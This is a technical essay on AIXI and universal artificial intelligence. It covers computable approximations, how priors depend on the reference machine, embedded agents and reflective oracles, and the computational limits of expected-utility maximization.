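For the policy, the outcome depends on whether actions tie. If one action is strictly better than the others, AIXI chooses it, and so does every agent from some point in the series onward. At an exact tie, the agents' choice may alternate forever along the series, like the colour of the point (1/3, 2/5) on the shrinking chequerboard, and the series fails the first step. Agents that are slow to switch actions do settle on one, but it may be slightly worse than the one AIXI would choose, so the series can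 fail the third step instead.

AIXI is therefore a benign idealization of how much reward an agent can expect under its own prior, but not always of what the agent does. When several actions are worth nearly the same, two agents could both be within ε of AIXI's value and still act quite differently.

### AIXItl

Agents that people have built or specified in detail usually replace parts of AIXI with methods that take less computation, rather than running the program just described. These agents therefore belong to other series, which may have other limits.

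Hutter himself proposed the first computable approximation, AIXItl. It considers every program of at most l bits that runs in at most t units of time per step. At each step, each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward its policy will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. To exclude programs that overestimate, it first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs proven never to do so.

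Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives the computation time for AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. Setup takes time proportional to P² × 2^P, where P is the maximum length of the proofs. Each later step takes time proportional to 2^l × t, where l is the maximum program length and t is the time allowed for each program. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, there are about 10³⁰ programs to run. At a microsecond each, one step would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, or three million times the age of the universe.

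AIXItl uses AIXI's standard of value but doesn't search through all possible futures. It is guaranteed to do at least as well as any policy within its limits whose claims have a short enough proof. The guarantee doesn't cover good policies that lack such a proof. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter says the best conceivable result would be an agent that runs in time t and does at least as well as every other agent that runs in time t. He thinks such an agent may not exist, and accepts an extra factor of 2^l in computation time as what one can realistically hope for.

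His first paper on AIXI also contains a version that limits the environments instead of the policies. It averages only over environments with programs of at most l bits that run in time t. This version keeps the mixture and the planning, and it again takes about 2^l times as much computation as planning for a single known environment.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness and colleagues built the first approximation of AIXI that a computer could run on nontrivial problems. They replaced AIXI's learning and planning components with separate approximations.

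AIXI plans by examining every possible future. Even with only two actions and two possible percepts, there are about 10¹² futures of 20 steps. The replacement for this search samples futures from the agent's model, and spends more of its samples on actions that did well in earlier ones. As the number of samples grows, its estimates converge to the values that a full search would find for that model and that number of steps.

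AIXI learns by averaging over all programs. Monte Carlo AIXI instead averages over prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones, and gives more weight to smaller trees. In the experiments, the trees could use 32 to 96 recent bits, and the agent planned 2 to 12 steps ahead.

The authors tested it on nine small problems without telling it the rules. One of them, called Tiger, hides a tiger behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 and the wrong one costs 100. Listening costs 1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 on average. After two reports that agree, the chance of being right is 97 per cent and opening gains 6.7, so a good player has to pay for information. Veness and colleagues report what the agent needed for optimal or nearly optimal play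 in eight of the games, including these:

| Game | Steps of experience | Simulated futures per move | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

The agent matched or beat two rival learning programs throughout. In a harder version of Tiger, where it could hear the tiger only while sitting and had to stand up before opening a door, it averaged a reward of 3.97 per step. With a planner that compared only first moves and then simulated random play, its average fell to −0.97, about what an agent would get by listening forever.

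The ninth game was a version of Pacman in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score rose with both experience and the number of simulated futures.

These results date from around 2010, and the games were small even then. They show that AIXI's structure can lead to a working program, as intended, but are weaker evidence that the program approaches AIXI. With more samples, its planning approaches a full search, but its learning approaches an average over trees, not over programs. For example, a very short program can generate an environment that shows a 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and otherwise a 0. A tree that uses only the last 96 bits fails once the gaps are longer than that, because the bits it uses before each 1 are then all zeros. Veness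 and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, and say that their agent could not cope with real images or sound. The agent also needed a separate rule that made it try random actions, because planning far enough ahead to find the benefit of exploring took too much computation.

### Neural networks trained on universal data

A later approach, from *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024), tries to recover the average over programs by training neural networks on the output of random programs. When a universal machine runs random bits as its program, the probability that its output begins with a given string equals the weight Solomonoff's prior gives that string. A network that learns to predict such outputs as well as possible therefore has to imitate Solomonoff induction.

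Some programs never stop, so the paper limits program length, the number of steps and output length. This gives a computable version of the prior, which rises toward the full prior as the limits are relaxed. The paper proves that the network's predictions would also converge if the network can represent the right predictions and training finds them, assumptions it calls unrealistic.

In these experiments, larger networks predicted better, and large networks trained on random programs transferred some of what they had learned to other tasks. The clearest comparison used data from simpler sources, for which the best possible predictions can be calculated. The largest transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and the largest LSTMs (an older type) matched this ideal. No such comparison is available for data from a universal machine, because the ideal predictor is uncomputable.

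Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much harm an imperfect imitation does. They measure a predictor's shortfall η by how many extra bits it would need, on average, to encode data drawn from the mixture. If an environment's program is K bits long, they show that the predictor's total squared error in that environment is at most about

1.1 × (K + η × 2^K)

up to constants that depend on the reference machine. With η at 0.01 bits, this gives about 22 for a 10-bit environment and 11,500 for a 20-bit one. The corresponding limits for exact Solomonoff induction are 7 and 14.

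Errors on the order of this large figure do occur. Li and Teng describe a predictor that copies the ideal one except after a particular rare string, when it guesses at random for a while. If the string has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, 10,000 random guesses add at most 0.01 bits to the average error. But in an environment that always produces the string, the predictor makes all 10,000 guesses. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order occur for infinitely many environments. Averaged over all environments by their prior weights, however, the extra error is only of the order of η.

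So a network can be close to the ideal on average and far from it in a particular complex environment. This is closer to the physicist's estimate for the plane than any of Leike and Hutter's results, but η is a distance from something uncomputable, and nobody knows its value for a real network. η also grows without limit as sequences get longer. For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence in which the predictor gives each symbol a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor's probability for the whole sequence therefore shrinks toward zero, while the mixture gives the sequence a fixed weight. The result can therefore apply to real networks only over a limited number of symbols.

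*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) claims more broadly that deep learning and transformers have probably brought us closer to universal induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments give this some support, at least for networks trained on suitable data. But the claim concerns only prediction, which is half of AIXI. The other half is choosing actions, and the experiments include no rewards or planning.

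### Replacing the planner or the environments

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), another recent paper, changes how the agent decides. Its agent, AIQI, uses universal induction to predict directly how much reward will follow each action, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not model its environment or search through possible futures. The paper proves that AIQI eventually comes within ε of optimal behaviour, provided that the class of hypotheses it considers includes the truth. AIQI therefore approaches AIXI's performance without the computation that planning requires, but its learning is still uncomputable because it relies on universal induction.

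Reflective AIXI instead changes the class of environments, using a special kind of oracle that lets the agent reason about others like itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* recommends it partly for its computability. Because one such oracle is limit computable, the agent can be approximated by a randomized program that can be stopped at any time. For ordinary AIXI, the paper notes, the comparable result holds only for an ε-optimal policy. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, as the paper acknowledges, and like Leike and Hutter's repaired agent, it gives no indication of how long the approximation must run.

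## AIXI's dependence on a reference machine and its place outside the world

AIXI's prior depends on the reference machine, so AIXI is a family of agents, one for each universal machine (a machine that can run any program) that could serve as the reference. Extra computing power brings an agent closer to one member of the family but does not help anyone choose between the members. It also does not solve a second problem, that the worlds AIXI considers do not contain AIXI.

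### Why the machine matters little for prediction

If a compiler of c bits lets machine V run any program written for machine U, then by the invariance theorem the shortest program for an environment on V is at most c bits longer than the shortest one on U. A predictor's total squared error is at most K ln 2, where K is the length of the shortest program, so switching from U to V raises this bound by at most c ln 2. For a 200-bit compiler, the increase is at most 139 over all future predictions combined.

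*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it can correct its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior makes an action look disastrous, the agent avoids that action and never finds out whether the prior was right. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but generally not the rewards of the actions it avoids.

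### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter prove that this can go as badly as possible. Take any computable policy π, such as always pressing the left of two buttons, and any small number ε. They construct a prior under which AIXI follows π for as long as π's expected reward stays above ε:

1. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but pays nothing ever again once the agent deviates.
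2. Because π is computable, ν belongs to the class of environments AIXI considers. One can therefore form a new universal mixture that gives ν a large weight, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. Their shares of the agent's belief stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).
4. Deviating earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ. It is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
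5. Following π is worth what ξ predicts, which is more than ε by assumption. AIXI therefore follows π.

With ε at 0.01, AIXI assigns a 99 per cent probability to receiving zero reward forever if it leaves the policy π, so it values leaving at 0.0099 at most. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because it makes the agent follow π, however arbitrary, to avoid a future without reward.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a poor policy π. Suppose that an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and that π gets only every third bit right. An agent that guesses at random earns 1/2 per bit on average, but AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π earns 1/3. In the long run it also forecasts this reward correctly, because it learns what its own policy yields. The prospect of a worthless future fails to deter the agent only if it cares about nothing beyond the next reward.

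A very small change of machine can cause this. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run programs written for the original machine, which is 7 bits for an ε of 0.01. Those 7 bits would raise the bound on a predictor's total squared error by about 5.

Other bad priors make AIXI fail in different ways. If only rewards from the first m steps count, Leike and Hutter can make AIXI indifferent between all policies. Their machine reads the first m bits of each program as a list of the steps at which to swap the agent's two actions. Every list has the same weight, so pressing left at a given step is as likely to have the effect of "right" as of "left", and AIXI's choices depend only on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXItl, Hutter's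 computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

One might hope to show that AIXI is the best agent by some standard that does not mention a machine. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal for every choice of machine. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every other policy is Pareto optimal too, including the policy of doing nothing. Their argument is short:

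1. Suppose that a policy π is not Pareto optimal. Some rival then does at least as well as π in every environment and better in one.
2. The two policies must differ, so there is a history that both could produce and after which they choose different actions.
3. Write an environment that reproduces this history, then pays 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other.
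4. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to contain only a finite history and a single action.
5. In this environment π does better than the rival, which contradicts the first step.

*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves a similar theorem for universal prediction, showing that the universal mixture is Pareto optimal under several measures of error. The theorem matters less for prediction because the bound on total error already guarantees good predictions in each computable environment.

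A second standard is the measure of intelligence defined by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same reference machine. If they use different machines, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

The measure is easy to rig. Suppose the prior gives weight 0.999 to an environment in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. If AIXI, built on a different reference machine, starts with the wrong action, it scores less than 0.001, while an agent that takes the right action and then does nothing useful scores more than 0.999.

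### Whether better agents have a single limit

For a fixed reference machine, Leike and Hutter's approximations approach AIXI in value. But people who call AIXI the limit of better and better agents usually mean the stronger claim that capable agents in general approach a single ideal, whoever builds them.

As a gas becomes thinner, its compressibility factor approaches 1, whatever the size of its molecules and however strongly they attract one another. By contrast, two research groups with unlimited computing power that started from different reference machines could end up with agents that disagree forever, because neither agent would take the actions that could show its prior to be wrong. Leike and Hutter prove that if an agent cares about only finitely many steps, every policy is AIXI's policy for some reference machine. Anyone who claims that real agents approach AIXI therefore has to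 specify the reference machine. Leike and Hutter accept this and call AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence.

The machines in these proofs seem contrived. The one behind the indifference prior, for example, has no program shorter than m bits. A natural machine might behave better, but nobody has found a definition of "natural" that settles the matter. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010. He imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with moves that need shorter compilers more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over machines. He found that none exists.

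Hutter suggested accepting only machines that have short compilers to and from some agreed machine. This would rule out a dogmatic prior for a complicated policy, because a compiler for the machine that produces this prior has to contain a description of the policy. It would not clearly rule out dogmatic priors for simple policies, such as doing nothing, because their descriptions are short. Leike and Hutter point out that the restriction also moves the problem to the choice of the agreed machine.

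A different reply is to judge agents by weak asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent's average value to approach the best possible in every computable environment. This standard doesn't depend on a reference machine. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp meets it, but AIXI does not.

Leike and Hutter doubt that it is a good standard. An agent that falls into an inescapable pit, where no action earns any reward, meets the standard perfectly from then on because it can do no better. BayesExp also has to try actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Policies that behave quite differently for a long time can all satisfy the standard, so it does not define a single ideal agent.

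The difficulty shrinks if mistakes can be undone. Leike and Hutter mention an older result of Hutter's that a Bayesian agent's value approaches the best possible if the agent can always return to any earlier situation and looks further and further ahead as it ages. The prior's bias persists in general because in some computable environments a single wrong action brings a permanent penalty, and a cautious agent cannot tell by looking whether it is in one.

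### An agent that plays from outside

The second obstacle is that AIXI is outside the world it reasons about. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate. They compare it to a person playing a video game. The player influences the game only by pressing buttons, and nothing in the game can alter the player. A real agent is embedded, meaning that it is part of the world it reasons about, so the world can damage the hardware it runs on.

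AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will choose the best action at every later step. A robot running something like AIXI could drop a heavy weight on its own computer, but the formula has no term for the agent's calculation stopping or for a damaged circuit making it choose badly. The closest things it can represent are an environment that stops sending percepts, which Leike and Hutter say one could interpret as the agent's death, and one that ignores the agent's actions from some point on.

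A defender of AIXI can argue that this is close enough. Under the recursive definition of value, rewards after the environment ends count as zero, so AIXI will avoid an action it expects to end the environment. But it may never come to expect this, because it cannot learn from its own destruction.

Whether AIXI drops the weight, and so whether the robot survives if dropping it is fatal, can depend on one bit of program length, which another reference machine could easily add or remove. Suppose that leaving the weight alone is worth 0.6, and dropping it is worth 0.7 if harmless and 0 if fatal. Two programs fit everything the robot has seen, one in which dropping the weight is harmless and one in which it is fatal. If the fatal program is 3 bits longer, its probability is 1/9, so dropping the weight is worth 0.62 and AIXI drops it. If the fatal program is only 2 bits longer, its probability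 is 1/5, so dropping the weight is worth 0.56 and AIXI leaves it alone.

Another part of the defence is that AIXI could be taught caution. A trainer could lower the reward whenever the robot moves a heavy object near its computer, or show it what happens to other machines when weights fall on them. AIXI would learn to associate such situations with low rewards and avoid them, without knowing that it is the computer.

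This seems right for dangers the trainer has thought of. But the caution comes from the trainer and the prior, not from AIXI's definition, and the dogmatic prior is an extreme case of such caution. An agent that is nearly certain that dropping the weight means zero reward forever will never drop it. That is reasonable caution if the danger is real, but if it isn't, the agent is stuck with a false belief it will never test.

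### The grain-of-truth problem

Other agents cause a similar difficulty. Suppose two AIXIs play matching pennies, in which each player shows one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Each AIXI's environment consists of the rules and the other AIXI. But no program computes AIXI's choices, so this environment is not in the class that AIXI considers. AIXI gives it zero weight, so the bound on prediction errors no longer applies.

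Giving AIXI a larger class of environments does not help by itself, because an agent that plans over a larger class is usually harder to compute than anything in the class, and so remains outside it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a different reason why adding the missing agent by hand fails. If we add this second agent's policy to what the first agent considers possible, the first agent's predictions change, and so does its best policy. The second agent then has to consider this new policy, which changes its best policy, and so on.

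Economists encountered this problem before AIXI existed. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever and learn about one another by Bayes' rule. They showed that if each player gives some positive probability to what the others actually do, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. They called this condition a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategies for players who give every strategy in the class some positive probability.

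*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members. The example uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better in any round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class consists of the strategies that cooperate until step t, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the opponent to start defecting at step 10 does best to start at step 9, which is also a strategy in the class.

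Players who consider only these strategies possible end up either cooperating forever or, after some point, both defecting forever. The example fails if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, because the best strategy is then no longer in the class. Before 2016, only small classes like the original one were known to contain the best strategy.

### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult about one another. A program can ask the oracle whether the probability that a program using random bits prints 1 is greater than p, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

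This freedom avoids the usual paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would make the oracle wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and a random answer is allowed.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions with values a and b. It constructs a program that prints 1 with probability (a − b + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal. Ties therefore don't prevent this agent from choosing, whereas they can stop an approximation of ordinary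 AIXI from ever settling on an action.

Random answers also remove the circularity in matching pennies, where the first player wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. If the oracle always led the first player to show heads, the second would do better with tails, but then the first would do better with tails too, and so on. In a single round between players who know each other's policies, the only consistent answers lead each to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

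Leike and colleagues prove that the class of environments computable with a reflective oracle includes every ordinary computable environment, as well as environments containing Bayesian agents whose priors cover the whole class. Each such agent therefore assigns the others positive prior probability, a condition known as a grain of truth.

They also show that one of these oracles is limit computable. A program can search for it in stages. At stage k, it assigns answers to the first k questions, each a probability rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k), and runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check that nothing contradicts the answers so far. If it cannot extend its answers to the next stage, it goes back and tries others. A reflective oracle is known to exist, so the search can always continue along some path. Each stage has finitely many options, so every answer eventually settles,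 although nobody can tell when it has.

A grain of truth does not remove the dependence on the prior. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing the game or even that there is an opponent. One agent's dogmatic prior makes it repeat heads, heads, tails forever, and the other's makes it always show heads. The first wins two rounds in three and the second wins one in three. Either could win every round by adapting to the other's play, but each expects to lose everything if it departs from its sequence.

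To avoid this, the paper replaces the Bayesian agents with ones that use Thompson sampling. Such an agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were certain of that environment, and then picks again. An agent that is 99 per cent certain that deviating is fatal will still pick some other environment about once in a hundred draws, and may then discover that deviating is harmless. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents do this, the probability that each is within ε of its best response approaches 1, even in an unknown game. But the agents explore in the risky way that Leike and Hutter criticized in BayesExp.

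### Later work on the grain of truth

The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that it therefore did not fully state or solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies a solution. It proves that Bayesian players who know the repeated game, and give some probability to every strategy computable with the oracle, eventually play nearly as they would in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing almost at random, although Bayes' rule does not require them to randomize.

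Earlier theorems seemed to rule out such a result. John Nachbar's theorems assume that for every randomizing strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that always picks an action the randomizing strategy is reasonably likely to pick. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy for which this fails. At step t, it queries the oracle for what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, so this strategy does the opposite of each of them at least once.

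Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that if small random amounts are added to the payoffs, two actions almost never have exactly equal values. Rational players then stop randomizing, and they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal. This answers the objection mathematically, but it makes the players' behaviour depend on exact ties created by the oracle.

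All the players must also consult the same oracle, which the paper acknowledges is hard to justify. It says the assumption makes more sense for a single agent that models itself, and suggests that members of a common culture might come close to sharing an oracle.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective oracles let AIXI's environment contain agents like AIXI. A more direct way to put the agent inside its world is to have it explain its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study the simplest version, joint AIXI, which applies the universal distribution to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program had produced both.

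They show that it can fail in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and its reward equals its choice. Ordinary AIXI's mixture gives this environment a fixed positive weight, so AIXI learns the rule whatever actions it takes. But for some sequences of actions, the probability under the joint distribution that the next reward will equal the action just taken never becomes reliably high, and the probability of the whole sequence of rewards falls to zero.

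To form a complete hypothesis, joint AIXI has to combine the rule "reward equals action" with some prediction of the actions, and no program can generate the harmful sequences of actions. The universal distribution also assigns some probability to programs that stop printing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if we rescale the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to 1 at each step, the predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment that never ends. The unscaled distribution therefore keeps assigning probability to there being no further reward, rather than continuing to favour the wrong reward. Whether rescaling also works in environments that involve chance is an open question.

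The failure may never occur in practice. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, but joint AIXI would choose its own, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would ever choose a sequence that causes the failure. They analyse the worst case because AIXI's actions do not come from any of the programs it considers, so the usual guarantees do not apply to those actions.

Self-AIXI, a related design, predicts its own later actions and chooses only the next one, instead of planning every later step. This comes closer to representing damage, since the agent need not assume that it will always choose well. Its inventors assumed that the agent's policy would be among those it considers possible, but they did not construct a class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues show that reflective oracles provide such a class.

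*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from November 2025, develops self-prediction furthest. Its agents have beliefs about universes that include both themselves and their surroundings. The paper proves that a "Reflective Universal Inductor" exists and offers it as an alternative to reflective oracles. This predictor can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. The paper's agents therefore have a grain of truth, and they converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of other agents.

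The new equilibrium can differ from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two copies of an agent play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If an agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability q, it expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7. In a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the other's choice as fixed, so both defect.

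The paper also argues that its prior favours such beliefs, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents. Some decision theorists reject this way of choosing, arguing that an agent's choice does not cause its copy's. The convergence theorem takes the rule for choosing as given, so it does not settle that dispute.

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone further in making the agent part of its world. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe, so anything can alter it. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that we can learn anything useful about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

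None of the universal agents among these repairs could run on a real computer, because they give some weight to every computable environment or universe, and no computable predictor can do that. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat improvements to itself. Its designer must also choose an oracle, in addition to a reference machine. Different reflective oracles can give different answers about programs that never finish, and Wyeth and colleagues note that some of these oracles are not even limit computable.

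## What a perfect expected-utility maximizer would have to compute

AIXI is an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is its total reward. Much of the difficulty of computing its choices comes from its universal prior, and an agent that considers fewer possibilities could avoid that difficulty. Whether a perfect maximizer can exist therefore depends on the problems it has to solve.

### The axioms and the theorem

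The usual case for maximizing expected utility starts from preferences among lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, it finds L at least as good as N.
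- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a gamble between L and any N to the same gamble with M in place of L.

An agent satisfies all four exactly when one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The numbers are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as on a temperature scale.

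Continuity lets us assign numerical utilities to outcomes. Suppose someone's best outcome is a week's holiday, with a utility of 1, and the worst is no holiday, with a utility of 0. If the person is indifferent between a weekend away and a 40 per cent chance of the week, the weekend has a utility of 0.4. A 30 per cent chance of the week has a utility of 0.3, so the person must prefer it to an even chance of the weekend or nothing, which has a utility of 0.2.

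The theorem describes preferences but doesn't give a procedure for choosing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the agent already has a preference between every two lotteries, and show that a utility function can summarize them all. An agent that looked up each preference in an enormous table would meet this assumption. For someone who can't decide between two lotteries, the theorem shows only which combinations of choices would be inconsistent.

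Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences among actions with uncertain results. But people who apply the theory usually work in the other direction, starting with utilities and probabilities and calculating what to choose.

### From a small table to a growing tree

For a small problem this calculation is easy. Suppose that the chance of rain is 0.3, and that the utilities are as follows:

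| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.73 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

A few-line program can do the multiplication and addition and choose the umbrella. Because the entries are exact fractions, it can also detect an exact tie, which a program that approximates AIXI cannot. A table with a thousand options and a thousand states of the world needs a million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in well under a second. So a perfect expected-utility maximizer can exist, and for problems like this one an ordinary program is enough.

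Planning ahead makes the problem grow. An agent with 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations at each step has 100 ways for each step to go, and 100ⁿ ways for n steps to go. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculates in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that one kilogram of matter can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ logical operations per second. If each branch of the tree takes only one operation, an exhaustive search takes this long:

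| Steps ahead | Branches | At 10¹⁸ operations per second | One kilogram at Lloyd's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 100 seconds | 2 × 10⁻³¹ seconds |
| 15 | 10³⁰ | 32,000 years | 2 × 10⁻²¹ seconds |
| 25 | 10⁵⁰ | 3 × 10²⁴ years | 0.2 seconds |
| 29 | 10⁵⁸ | 3 × 10³² years | 7 months |
| 35 | 10⁷⁰ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ years | 6 × 10¹¹ years |

The speed in the third column is roughly that of the fastest supercomputers. At Lloyd's limit, six more steps lengthen a search from seven months to about forty times the age of the universe. Using more matter helps little. Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the whole universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations so far, enough for 60 steps.

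These times are probably too short. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives speed limits about a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for computers that perform many operations at once, and about a billion times lower for those that perform one at a time. At a thousandth of Lloyd's limit, the 29-step search would take nearly 600 years.

But the table counts the computation needed by only one method, and better methods can need much less. This search works back from the last step, which is already an improvement on comparing whole policies. For only three steps, a policy has to specify one of ten actions in each of 1 + 10 + 100 situations, so there are 10¹¹¹ policies, while the tree has a million branches. Showing that the problem itself is hard requires a result that covers every possible method.

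### How hard inference and planning are

Before choosing, a maximizer often has to calculate some probabilities from others. Fifty yes-or-no variables have about 10¹⁵ combinations of values, too many to list conveniently. A Bayesian network avoids listing them by recording which variables directly influence which others. If each variable depends directly on at most three others, 400 numbers are enough to determine the probability of every combination.

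In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every network would also give fast methods for a large class of puzzles and scheduling problems. Researchers have searched for such methods for decades without finding any. Here "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, though nobody has proved it.

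We can see the difficulty by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Take a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as "A or B" and "not A, or C". Let a fair coin set each variable, and add a final node that is true when all the conditions hold. Here 4 of the 8 ways to set A, B and C satisfy both conditions, so the final node is true with probability 1/2. With n variables, its probability is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether such puzzles have solutions is NP-hard. Choosing is just as hard as calculating the probability, because a bet that costs half of 2^(−n) and pays 1 if the final node is true is worth taking exactly when there is a solution.

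An agent that tolerated tiny losses could ignore that bet. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating probabilities in these networks to within any error below 1/2 is also NP-hard. Suppose a fast method could estimate the probability of A, given that the final node is true, to this accuracy.

1. If the estimate is 1/2 or more, the true probability is above zero, so a puzzle that has any solution has one in which A is true. If the estimate is lower, it has one in which A is false.
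2. Fix A accordingly, and do the same for B, C and the rest.
3. Check whether the resulting values satisfy every condition. If they do not, the puzzle has no solution.

The method would therefore solve any such puzzle with one estimate per variable. Allowing a margin of error makes AIXI's policy limit-computable, but it does not make this calculation fast.

Planning can be harder still. Leike and Hutter summarize others' proofs about agents that know exactly how their environment works. If the agent also sees the environment's complete state at each step, it can plan in time that grows as a fixed power of the number of states. If part of the state is hidden, as in the game with the tiger, deciding whether any policy's expected reward exceeds a given threshold is PSPACE-complete. Most computer scientists consider such problems harder than the puzzles above. The problem remains PSPACE-complete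 even if the agent's actions never change the hidden part, as when a doctor orders tests that don't affect the illness. With no limit on the number of steps, planning with hidden states is undecidable, meaning no program gets every case right, but if future rewards are discounted, a program can still come within ε of the best value.

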